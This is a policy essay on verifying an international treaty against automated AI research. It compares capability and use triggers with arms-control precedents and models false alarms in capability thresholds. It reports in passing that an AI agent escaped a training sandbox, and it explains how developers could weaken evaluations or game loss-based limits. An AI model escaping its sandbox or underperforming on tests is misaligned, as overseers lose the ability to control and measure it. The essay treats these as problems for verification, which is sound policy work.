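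A company's intent can also change overnight without any change to the model's weights, and a capability rule would cover the model before and after. Capability can change too, since a better scaffold or a larger computing budget may push a model past the threshold after inspectors have left. But those improvements take work and chips, while a company may be able to change its plans in one meeting. A use trigger would catch the new plan once the company acted on it, provided that inspectors were monitoring continuously.

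Supporters of capability triggers also argue that a model's danger does not depend on who built it, since a rival could steal a model that its developer only meant to sell, or the developer's own government could seize it. The weights can be taken this way, but running them also requires chips. Ten thousand copies of an automated researcher need a large data center, so a thief with a few hundred chips would gain much less than the company that built the model. A treaty could account for this by applying the trigger only to those who hold both a capable model and enough chips to run it at scale.

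In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues treat superpowers and rogue actors differently. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the intent of superpowers, and they want to limit the capabilities of terrorists and other rogue actors, who are harder to predict. By that reasoning, the United States and China could regulate how each uses AI researchers while jointly keeping the weights away from everyone else.

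### The case for use

A capability threshold would cover ordinary products as well as research systems. Leading commercial models already do well at research engineering, and customers will keep paying for better coding agents. Negotiators could set the threshold at open-ended research, but that would exclude products only until they improved. Crossing the threshold would be very costly if it led to a ban on selling the model, but only a nuisance if it led to a few weeks of inspection.

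A capability rule also penalizes general progress, because models that improve in one field usually improve in others. A company trying to build a better assistant for chemists could cross the threshold without ever working on AI research. Some supporters of a halt accept this because they see general progress as the danger, but it is a serious drawback for governments that want to keep most of AI's benefits. Moonshot's limited success in reducing its model's hacking ability suggests that developers couldn't easily avoid the problem by removing one skill.

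A capability rule leaves the harmful act unregulated, which I expect is the argument for a use-based rule that negotiators would find hardest to dismiss. Suppose two companies have the same model, which scores just below the treaty's threshold. One sells it, and the other runs 100,000 copies around the clock on its own research. Only the second company is doing what the treaty is meant to prevent, but the rule treats them alike. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), policy director at the Future of Life Institute, made a demand about conduct that fits this kind of case, urging countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) until researchers have made it safe.

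Under rules about use, though, automated research may run for weeks before inspectors find it, and MIRI doubts that rivals would then have time to respond. Companies could also disguise the research with the one-click approvals mentioned earlier. Inspectors could look at what the models are asked to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that many companies already screen requests for prohibited uses. Adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the screening covers everything would be hard.

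### States that want what the treaty would stop

Hendrycks and colleagues object to plans in which a hazardous test result leads to a voluntary halt. Militaries want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking and autonomous operation, so a high score could make a government more eager to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. They also expect states to break their promises unless threatened with force.

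The objection applies even more to research automation, which could speed up work on every other weapon. But a government might want an automated researcher either for the advantage it would bring or because it fears a rival is about to get one. Verification can reduce that fear. If rivals can also credibly threaten to disable any project they discover, verification can reduce the hope of an advantage too.

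Verification would have to cover much more than declared checkpoints to achieve this. Each state would need confidence that its rival has no hidden data center, which testing declared models cannot provide. Each state would also have to learn of a violation early enough to stop the project, and its rival would have to believe that it would act.

Monitoring also has to be affordable. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave rivals less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research, matched by both sides, extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends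 it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they illustrate how much longer an agreement could last with cheaper monitoring.

### A ban by purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. Under the definition published by its inspectorate, the OPCW, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) also lists law enforcement, including riot control. Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd, even though the convention bans its use as a method of warfare. Because the definition doesn't name specific substances, it also covers poisons not yet invented.

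Inspectors can't see a purpose, so the definition also requires something they can check, that the types and quantities of a chemical fit the stated purpose. A laboratory needs grams of sarin to test gas masks, but a government would have no plausible explanation for holding tonnes of it. The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Sarin is in Schedule 1, for chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Phosgene, a First World War poison gas that industry now uses to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. States must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit those that make more than 200.

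An AI treaty could copy the condition about types and quantities. The type would be the model's capability profile, and the quantity would be the computing power the developer uses to run it for research. If a company declared a commercial product but used most of its chips to run in-house research agents, the quantity would not fit the declared purpose. The schedules are harder to copy because AI has few equivalents of sarin. A model that can automate research will usually have many other uses, as phosgene does.

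Under the Convention's toughest provision, any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that no member has ever requested one. An AI treaty would probably depend on such inspections much more, since a single hidden data center could cause most of the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

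### Counting by capability: SALT II

In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. Many of the newer missiles had MIRVs, warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. The treaty set lower ceilings for launchers of those missiles.

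The negotiators solved the counting problem by ignoring what was in any particular silo. According to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, every launcher of a type that had been tested with a MIRVed missile counted as MIRVed. All launchers of the Soviet RS-18 missile counted as MIRVed, even though the missile had flown with a single warhead as well as with several. So did every intercontinental missile launcher at two Soviet sites, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

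SALT II also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of intercontinental missile than that type had carried in tests. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with up to seven warheads but had deployed it with no more than three. The later START I treaty counted warheads as well as launchers. In the text hosted by Equipo Nizkor, a new missile type counts as carrying the most warheads it has been tested with.

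A state could have tried to lower its warhead count by testing a new missile with only a few warheads, much as a developer might weaken a checkpoint. START I guarded against this by setting a minimum count for some new types of missile. The minimum was 40% of the weight the missile could carry, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. A missile that could carry 4,000 kilograms, with a lightest warhead of 300 kilograms, would count as having at least five warheads even if its owner had tested it with one.

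Negotiators could apply the same rules to AI. Every copy of a model would be assigned the best score that any version of it had achieved under any scaffold, so the developer would gain nothing by showing inspectors a weak version. A minimum score based on training compute or pretraining loss would cover models that the developer had never tested properly. But companies test models in private, whereas missile tests are visible from outside. SALT II prohibited deliberate concealment, including encrypting test data when this impeded verification. An AI treaty could similarly prohibit hiding evaluation records or weakening a checkpoint, so that inspectors could prove cheating without proving what the model was for.

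For bombers, the treaty used "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that an airplane could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six months, because they were the same type as one of its bombers. By that standard, neither a product label nor an instruction to refuse research tasks would distinguish a commercial model, since its owner could remove either in minutes. A restriction in the data center might distinguish it, such as connections between chips fast enough to serve customers but too slow for large-scale training. That would prevent such training at the site, though the chips could still run research agents.

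The parties to SALT II could not agree on whether the Soviet Backfire's capability made it a heavy bomber, so they relied partly on stated intent. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the airplane intercontinental range, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter called these commitments essential to the treaty. Satellites could not verify the Soviet Union's intention, but the production cap limited the harm if that intention changed.

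The United States never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Still, Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that Carter and then Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, so the rules were usable even between governments that barely trusted each other.

### When the two uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapons technologies to explain why arms control succeeds with some and fails with others. It rates each technology on how easily outsiders can distinguish its military and civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, but close inspection of a widely used technology exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Technologies with both problems fall into what the paper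 calls a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerge.

A spacecraft that clears debris can resemble one that attacks satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to tell them apart could reveal too much about other American systems. Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, but it is separate from most of what a state wants to hide. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear plants, but it also saw that inspections would show Moscow it was not building a bomb. Chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, but chemistry is used throughout industry, and companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

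Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Their criteria for telling uses apart help explain why a commercial model is hard to distinguish from an automated researcher. The weights may be identical, the training may differ only near the end, and converting one into the other may take minutes. Only deployment differs clearly, because one serves customers and the other runs experiments in-house. This favors basing treaty obligations on how a model is used, at least for prohibitions.

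Their pessimism about disclosure may not last. The theory deliberately holds monitoring technology constant, and a secure enclave that released only a verdict would expose far less than a human inspector would. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project complied. Neither method is ready for use between rival states, so for now AI belongs close to the dead zone.

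### What sets off the duty in current proposals

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), bases its obligations on computing power. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It uses compute because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Compute is a measurable stand-in for danger, as explosive yield was in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and as pretraining loss would be under OpenAI's recent proposal.

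The draft agreement sets the same strict limit for products and research systems. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what the agreement would allow. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms.

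*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same compute limits and presumes that a developer who exceeds them without authorization aims to create superintelligence, so inspectors would need to prove only the size of the run.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover existing products, which is the usual complaint about capability rules. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

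*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* starts from prohibited research activities, whether people or AI systems carry them out, and lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce the ban. Small experiments would be very hard to find. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Testing an idea at large scale takes far more, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching a project at that stage.

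The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is studying how AI systems are configured for use. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Relevant details might include whether a model can change its own training code and whether a person must approve the change. This focus comes closest to the conduct that worries strategists, but the institute acknowledged when it launched the project that there are no agreed signals for when such behavior should lead to closer monitoring.

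| Proposal | What sets off the duty | What follows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training compute | Monitoring, then prohibition | Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit every year |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Listed traits | Prohibition | Ordinary products may have the traits |
| *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | Restricted research | Prohibition | Small experiments are almost invisible |
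| Institute for Security and Technology's initiative | Configurations of use | Stronger safeguards | Nobody has agreed on the warning signs |

### Inspecting capable models and prohibiting one use of them

The 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty suggests a way to combine triggers. States without nuclear weapons may produce fissile material, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, as long as international inspectors can verify that its use is peaceful. The treaty bans them only from acquiring the weapon. An AI treaty could likewise let developers train and sell models that are good at AI research. If a model scored above a set threshold, its developer would have to open its chip accounts and the logs of its in-house agents to inspectors. The treaty would ban only AI research run without human direction.

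Such a treaty would rely less on test scores. In the earlier illustration, a pass raised the probability from 10% to 12%, which is a poor reason to stop a project but a reasonable one to look further. If inspectors then found the logs with a likelihood ratio of 12, the probability would reach about 61%, assuming the two findings are independent. The developer of a commercial product that crossed the line would face only an inspection. Governments might also resist the treaty less, because they could keep a capable model and would give up only one use of it.

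The prohibition would need a numerical limit, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a developer could get around the phrase "without human direction" by having someone approve the work with one click. A cap on the chip-hours that a developer may spend on in-house research agents would be easier to check. It would also restrict some of the assistance that the treaty is meant to allow, so the two sides would have to negotiate its size.

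A developer could still avoid inspection by keeping its score below the threshold, so large training runs should trigger inspection whatever the score. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty similarly requires states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and lets inspectors demand checkpoints and order a pause if they find worrying capabilities. Those figures are far too low for a treaty that permits frontier products, but negotiators could raise them and keep the sequence of reporting, inspection and possible pause.

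The hybrid is weakest where AI differs from nuclear weapons. A country with enriched uranium still has to build a bomb, while a company with a capable model and enough chips could reassign the chips to prohibited work in an afternoon. *The Closing Window* (Scher et al., 2026) accepts that governments would have to monitor inference once catastrophically dangerous models exist. They could look for prohibited work, such as AI research, or allow chips to run only approved models. The paper argues for stopping before anyone trains such models, partly because controls on inference are more invasive. Hidden data centers would also become more dangerous, because their operators could use a model to do the research instead of recruiting scarce experts.

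The hybrid can therefore work only while inspectors can find a prohibited project, and rivals can stop it, before it produces a decisive lead. In October 2026, people were still directing the research at Anthropic, and a company that switched to automation would probably need time to benefit. If a future model could gain such a lead from a month of unsupervised work, monthly inspections would come too late. The treaty would then have to restrict possession of the model itself, and a developer whose model's ability was overestimated could lose the whole model rather than undergo a few weeks of inspection.

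## Writing a capability threshold that tolerates error and gaming

How negotiators write the threshold largely determines how often a treaty would penalize a model that complied with it. They must decide what inspectors measure, who runs the tests, how much elicitation the tests require, what score is too high, and what happens to a developer whose model reaches it. These choices depend on each other. For example, a rough test is good enough if a high score only gives inspectors access to a company's records, but not if the company could lose its model.

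### What to measure and who measures it

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to base a capability limit on. Understanding AI reports that leading models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% by 2023, then to only 90.2% in 2025. A limit of 92%, just below the exam's practical ceiling, would soon have failed to separate models of very different strength.

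An index lasts longer because its maintainers can add harder tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, and that developers can tune models to benchmarks without improving them overall. Negotiators of a treaty on research automation could apply the same method to research tests like those in the sample battery, but they would still have to show that a high score indicates danger. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors can verify that a model scores below some level without knowing whether staying below it addresses the original concern.

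Treaty inspectors would need more independence than outside testers have today. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, which could edit the summary. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an October review of misalignment risks, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. Under a treaty, each side's inspectors could run the agreed tests separately on the same weights, and the treaty could set a rule for combining their scores.

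The treaty should also state a minimum amount of elicitation, or the two teams will argue about whether a low score comes from a weak model or weak elicitation. It also needs a rule for developers who refuse to allow the fine-tuning, scaffolds or token budgets that this minimum requires. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear nonproliferation, a refusal to cooperate can itself raise a presumption of cheating. The treaty could make refusal a violation in its own right.

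### Setting the level

Suppose the limit is 150 on a research index. Inspectors know from earlier trials that their tests understate a model's full ability by 5 points on average, and that random error adds a standard error of 3 points. A model exactly at the limit will then score 145 on average. With normally distributed errors, 5% of scores fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the average. To miss no more than 5% of models at the limit, inspectors must therefore act at

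145 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 140.

A model with a true level of 143 is seven points below the limit. But it scores 138 on average, only two points below the action level, so it triggers a false alarm just under 25% of the time.

| True level | Average score | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | 133 | 1% |
| 140 | 135 | 5% |
| 143 | 138 | 25% |
| 145 | 140 | 49% |
| 147 | 142 | 74% |
| 150 | 145 | 95% |

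A developer that wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm has to stay about 10 points below the limit. Epoch AI finds that its own index has been rising by 14 points a year, so that margin equals about eight and a half months of progress. Companies would give up this progress even if no alarm ever went off.

The 5-point understatement does little harm if inspectors know its size, because they can correct for it, but uncertainty about its size does much more. If the average understatement could plausibly be 2 or 8 points instead of 5, this uncertainty adds a second error with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The combined error is then 4.2 points, which lowers the action level to 138, and the compliant model sets off an alarm half the time.

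Averaging repeated tests reduces random error. If the understatement is known, averaging two independent tests of each model cuts the false-alarm rate for the compliant model from 25% to 5%. Averaging doesn't correct for a weak scaffold that both tests share. Repeating tests without averaging makes false alarms more likely. If inspectors test ten checkpoints of the compliant model and act on any score above 140, they have about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm. A rule borrowed from missile treaties, assigning every copy of a model the best score any version has achieved, would have this flaw unless "best" means the best average over a set number of runs.

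The assumed standard error is realistic. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which implies a standard error of about 2. A secret model from a hostile developer would be harder to measure. A real treaty using Epoch's scale would need a limit well above 150, because leading models passed that score over a year ago.

### What a false alarm costs

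Suppose inspectors test 20 models in a year. Eighteen have a true level of 143 and two have reached 150. On average, 4.4 of the 18 compliant models and 1.9 of the other two set off the alarm, so about 70% of alarms are false.

A false alarm wastes some money and a few weeks if it leads only to another round of tests, but if the rival takes it as grounds for sabotage, the result could be a destroyed data center and retaliation. Other states would notice that opening checkpoints to inspectors had made an attack more likely, and some would stop allowing inspections.

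Let p be the probability that a model is over the limit, F the cost of acting against a compliant project, and M the cost of leaving a real violator alone. Acting is worthwhile only if

p / (1 − p) > F / M.

After one alarm in this example, the odds on the left are about 0.43, so sabotage would make sense only if missing a violator were more than twice as bad as attacking an innocent project. A government that believes a rival's superintelligence would leave it powerless may well judge that it is, and would then attack on evidence that is wrong 70% of the time. Better evidence is the main protection against this, so the treaty has to provide a second result before anyone acts on the first.

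In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of the computing work that a slowdown should restrict. They would rather restrict harmless work than let harmful work through, because companies will relabel their projects to escape the rule. This seems right for a cap on computing power, where a misclassified project loses some chips, but it would be reckless if misclassification could start a conflict.

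Negotiators can attach different responses to different scores. A model exactly at the limit would score above 152 only 1% of the time, so a score that high is strong evidence of a violation.

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 140 | The developer carries on until the next scheduled test |
| 140 to 152 | Both teams test again, and the developer opens its chip accounts and the logs of its in-house agents; sales continue |
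| Above 152 | The developer stops using the model for research while a joint commission checks for cheating on the tests and faults in them |

If inspectors averaged four independent tests, the middle band would narrow by half, to between 142.5 and 148.5. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. No treaty can physically prevent a state from acting alone to sabotage its rival, but a fixed retesting period would at least give the accused state a chance to clear itself.

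### The 150-kiloton limit

Governments have used a poorly measured threshold before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976.

Each side estimated the other's yields from earthquake recordings. The usual formula was

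magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

where a depends on the rock under the test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal from Kazakhstan. If the difference in a is 0.35 and b is 0.8, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would get about 410 kilotons. American analysts did apply a correction, but they disagreed for years about how large it should be.

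Even with the right correction, American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test with a best estimate of 150 kilotons might have been 75 or 300. In 1984, the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union denied it and accused the United States of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance once analysts corrected properly for the rock.

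The two governments addressed the problem with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The American method estimated the yield to within about 30% by measuring how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The two sides also exchanged data on earlier tests to calibrate their seismic estimates. In 1990 they signed a new verification protocol, and the treaty came into force that December.

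A similar experiment could measure the elicitation gap. Each side would record in a sealed file the best score its own engineers had got from each of several retired models, then hand the models over. Inspectors would test the models and then open the files. With ten models and a standard error of 3 points per model, they would know the average understatement to within about 1 point. In the example where uncertainty about the understatement pushed the false-alarm rate to 50%, this precision would lower the rate to about 28%. A developer could enter a false score in the file, and retired models might be easier to elicit than new ones, so the parties would have to repeat the exercise.

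Two other features of the nuclear treaty are worth copying. The parties agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though they would be a reason for consultation. The 1990 protocol also gave each side the right to measure yields on site for tests planned above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, so closer inspection began long before a violation was likely, as it would at a score of 140. But the meaning of a model's score can change over the years, unlike that of a kiloton, and a developer can coach a model to score below its ability.

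### OpenAI's common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a threshold based on pretraining loss. Pachocki published the company's loss curve and proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone for meeting that condition is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

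OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve, and would tie the first one to whether people can still monitor what models do. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, came "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

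Loss needs little elicitation and reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not account for. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. The main weakness of loss is that it does not reflect post-training, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. This is one reason Kaplan objects to basing a limit on it. Ivanov estimates that capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if results from open-weight models also hold for the leading companies.

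Half speed may not be enough for a treaty on research automation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap. A cap would also push companies toward post-training. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the stock of unused methods an overhang. If someone stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, much of the delay could disappear quickly.

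A developer could also game the measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while hardly hurting the abilities that matter. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any correct token that contains a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

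Subtler versions would work too. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, the loss on that token is 13.8, compared with an average of perhaps 0.70. Doing this on one token in 220 would raise the average to 0.76 and hide nearly five months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Inspectors who looked at the loss on each token would see the spikes. A developer might instead make the model overconfident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favor the more accurate model. For example, on questions with two options, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% sure has a loss of 0.69, while one that is right 80% of the time and always 80% sure has a loss of 0.50. Inspectors could largely undo this trick by rescaling the model's probabilities before measuring the loss.

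Davidmanheim's own complaint is that average loss per token isn't comparable between companies. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company's software divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,100, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.64, and a rule against losses below 0.68 would catch only the second. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach an uncorrected limit first. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and, correctly, that adjusting for tokens is not hard. Davidmanheim answers that a company acting in good faith wouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

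Larsen and colleagues know about these problems but still support a limit if a reasonable third party runs it. Auditors could read the training code and data and briefly train the model to recover anything the company had obscured. They would probably catch gross cheating, and the rule could improve over time. Larsen and colleagues also argue that a limit isn't harmful just because it is incomplete, and that an overhang is worth accepting if the time gained matters more than the faster progress later. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because limits on finished models let research continue. That objection is hard to answer for the treaty discussed here, since the parties want to restrain the research itself.

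Kaplan instead suggests combining several measures. A treaty could use loss as an early warning at the end of pretraining, a research index after post-training, and the share of research that AI leads once staff are using the model. If each measure has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm and any one alarm triggers obligations, the chance of triggering them falsely is 14%. Requiring all three alarms would make false triggers rarer, but a cheating developer could then avoid the obligations by gaming only one measure. A reasonable compromise is to let any one alarm start an inspection and require at least two for anything harsher.

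### How companies draw the line

Most of AI companies' existing thresholds for research automation describe an effect on the company rather than a score. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches "High" if, relative to 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

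Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

These definitions describe what strategists fear more closely than any benchmark does, but they would be hard to use in a treaty, because an outsider can't test a model against "a researcher at Anthropic" without knowing what such researchers do. Sustained acceleration is also a late signal, because by the time a company has worked five times as fast for several months, its rivals may have lost their chance to respond.

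Companies have often relied on asking their own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers automated research, and found that the employee survey it cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small sample. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen employees believes that a model can replace a junior researcher, as many as 14% of all employees could still believe it, at 95% confidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It also objected that the report overlooked large speedups that fall short of full automation.

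The next report led to a sharper disagreement. METR examined a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report along with extensive unpublished data. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If an invited evaluator with unusually good access couldn't settle whether a company's models had crossed the company's own threshold, two rival governments would do no better with a threshold defined in words.

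An early-warning threshold that misses only 5% of crossings has to go off when a crossing is merely plausible, as in the numerical example. The drafters should therefore decide in advance what consequences a plausible crossing justifies. Companies may resist admitting a plausible crossing if the public would read it as a confession, which is another reason to attach only mild consequences to the first alarm.

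### Revising the threshold

Tests measure ability less precisely as models come closer to solving every task. On a test of 100 independent tasks with a steepness of 0.1 in the index formula, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 2 points if it solves half of the tasks and 4.6 points if it solves 95% of them. With an error of 4.6 points, the action level in the earlier example would fall to about 137, and the compliant model at 143 would set off a false alarm more than half the time. A treaty could require inspectors to replace a test once models near the limit solve, say, 85% of it, or once the questions leak.

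New tests can shift the whole scale, so inspectors should keep a set of retired models and run the old and new versions of the index on all of them. If the new version rates them 4 points higher on average, the limit moves from 150 to 154 to stay roughly as strict as before. Without such a rule, each government would prefer whichever revision favored its own companies' models.

Approvals should expire, because scaffolds keep improving after a model has passed. A limit on loss would also allow stronger systems as post-training improved, unless the parties kept tightening it.

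A yearly review could come too late. At 14 points a year, models cross the 10-point margin in eight and a half months, and at twice that pace they cross it in just over four. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The parties could agree to hold an early review whenever the method detects a doubling, but two to three of the roughly four months would already have passed.

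The two governments may also fail to agree on new tests. If the old tests stayed in force, a state that wanted a weak treaty could block every revision and wait until the scores meant nothing. The default should discourage delay, for example by treating any model that the old tests can no longer measure as over the limit.
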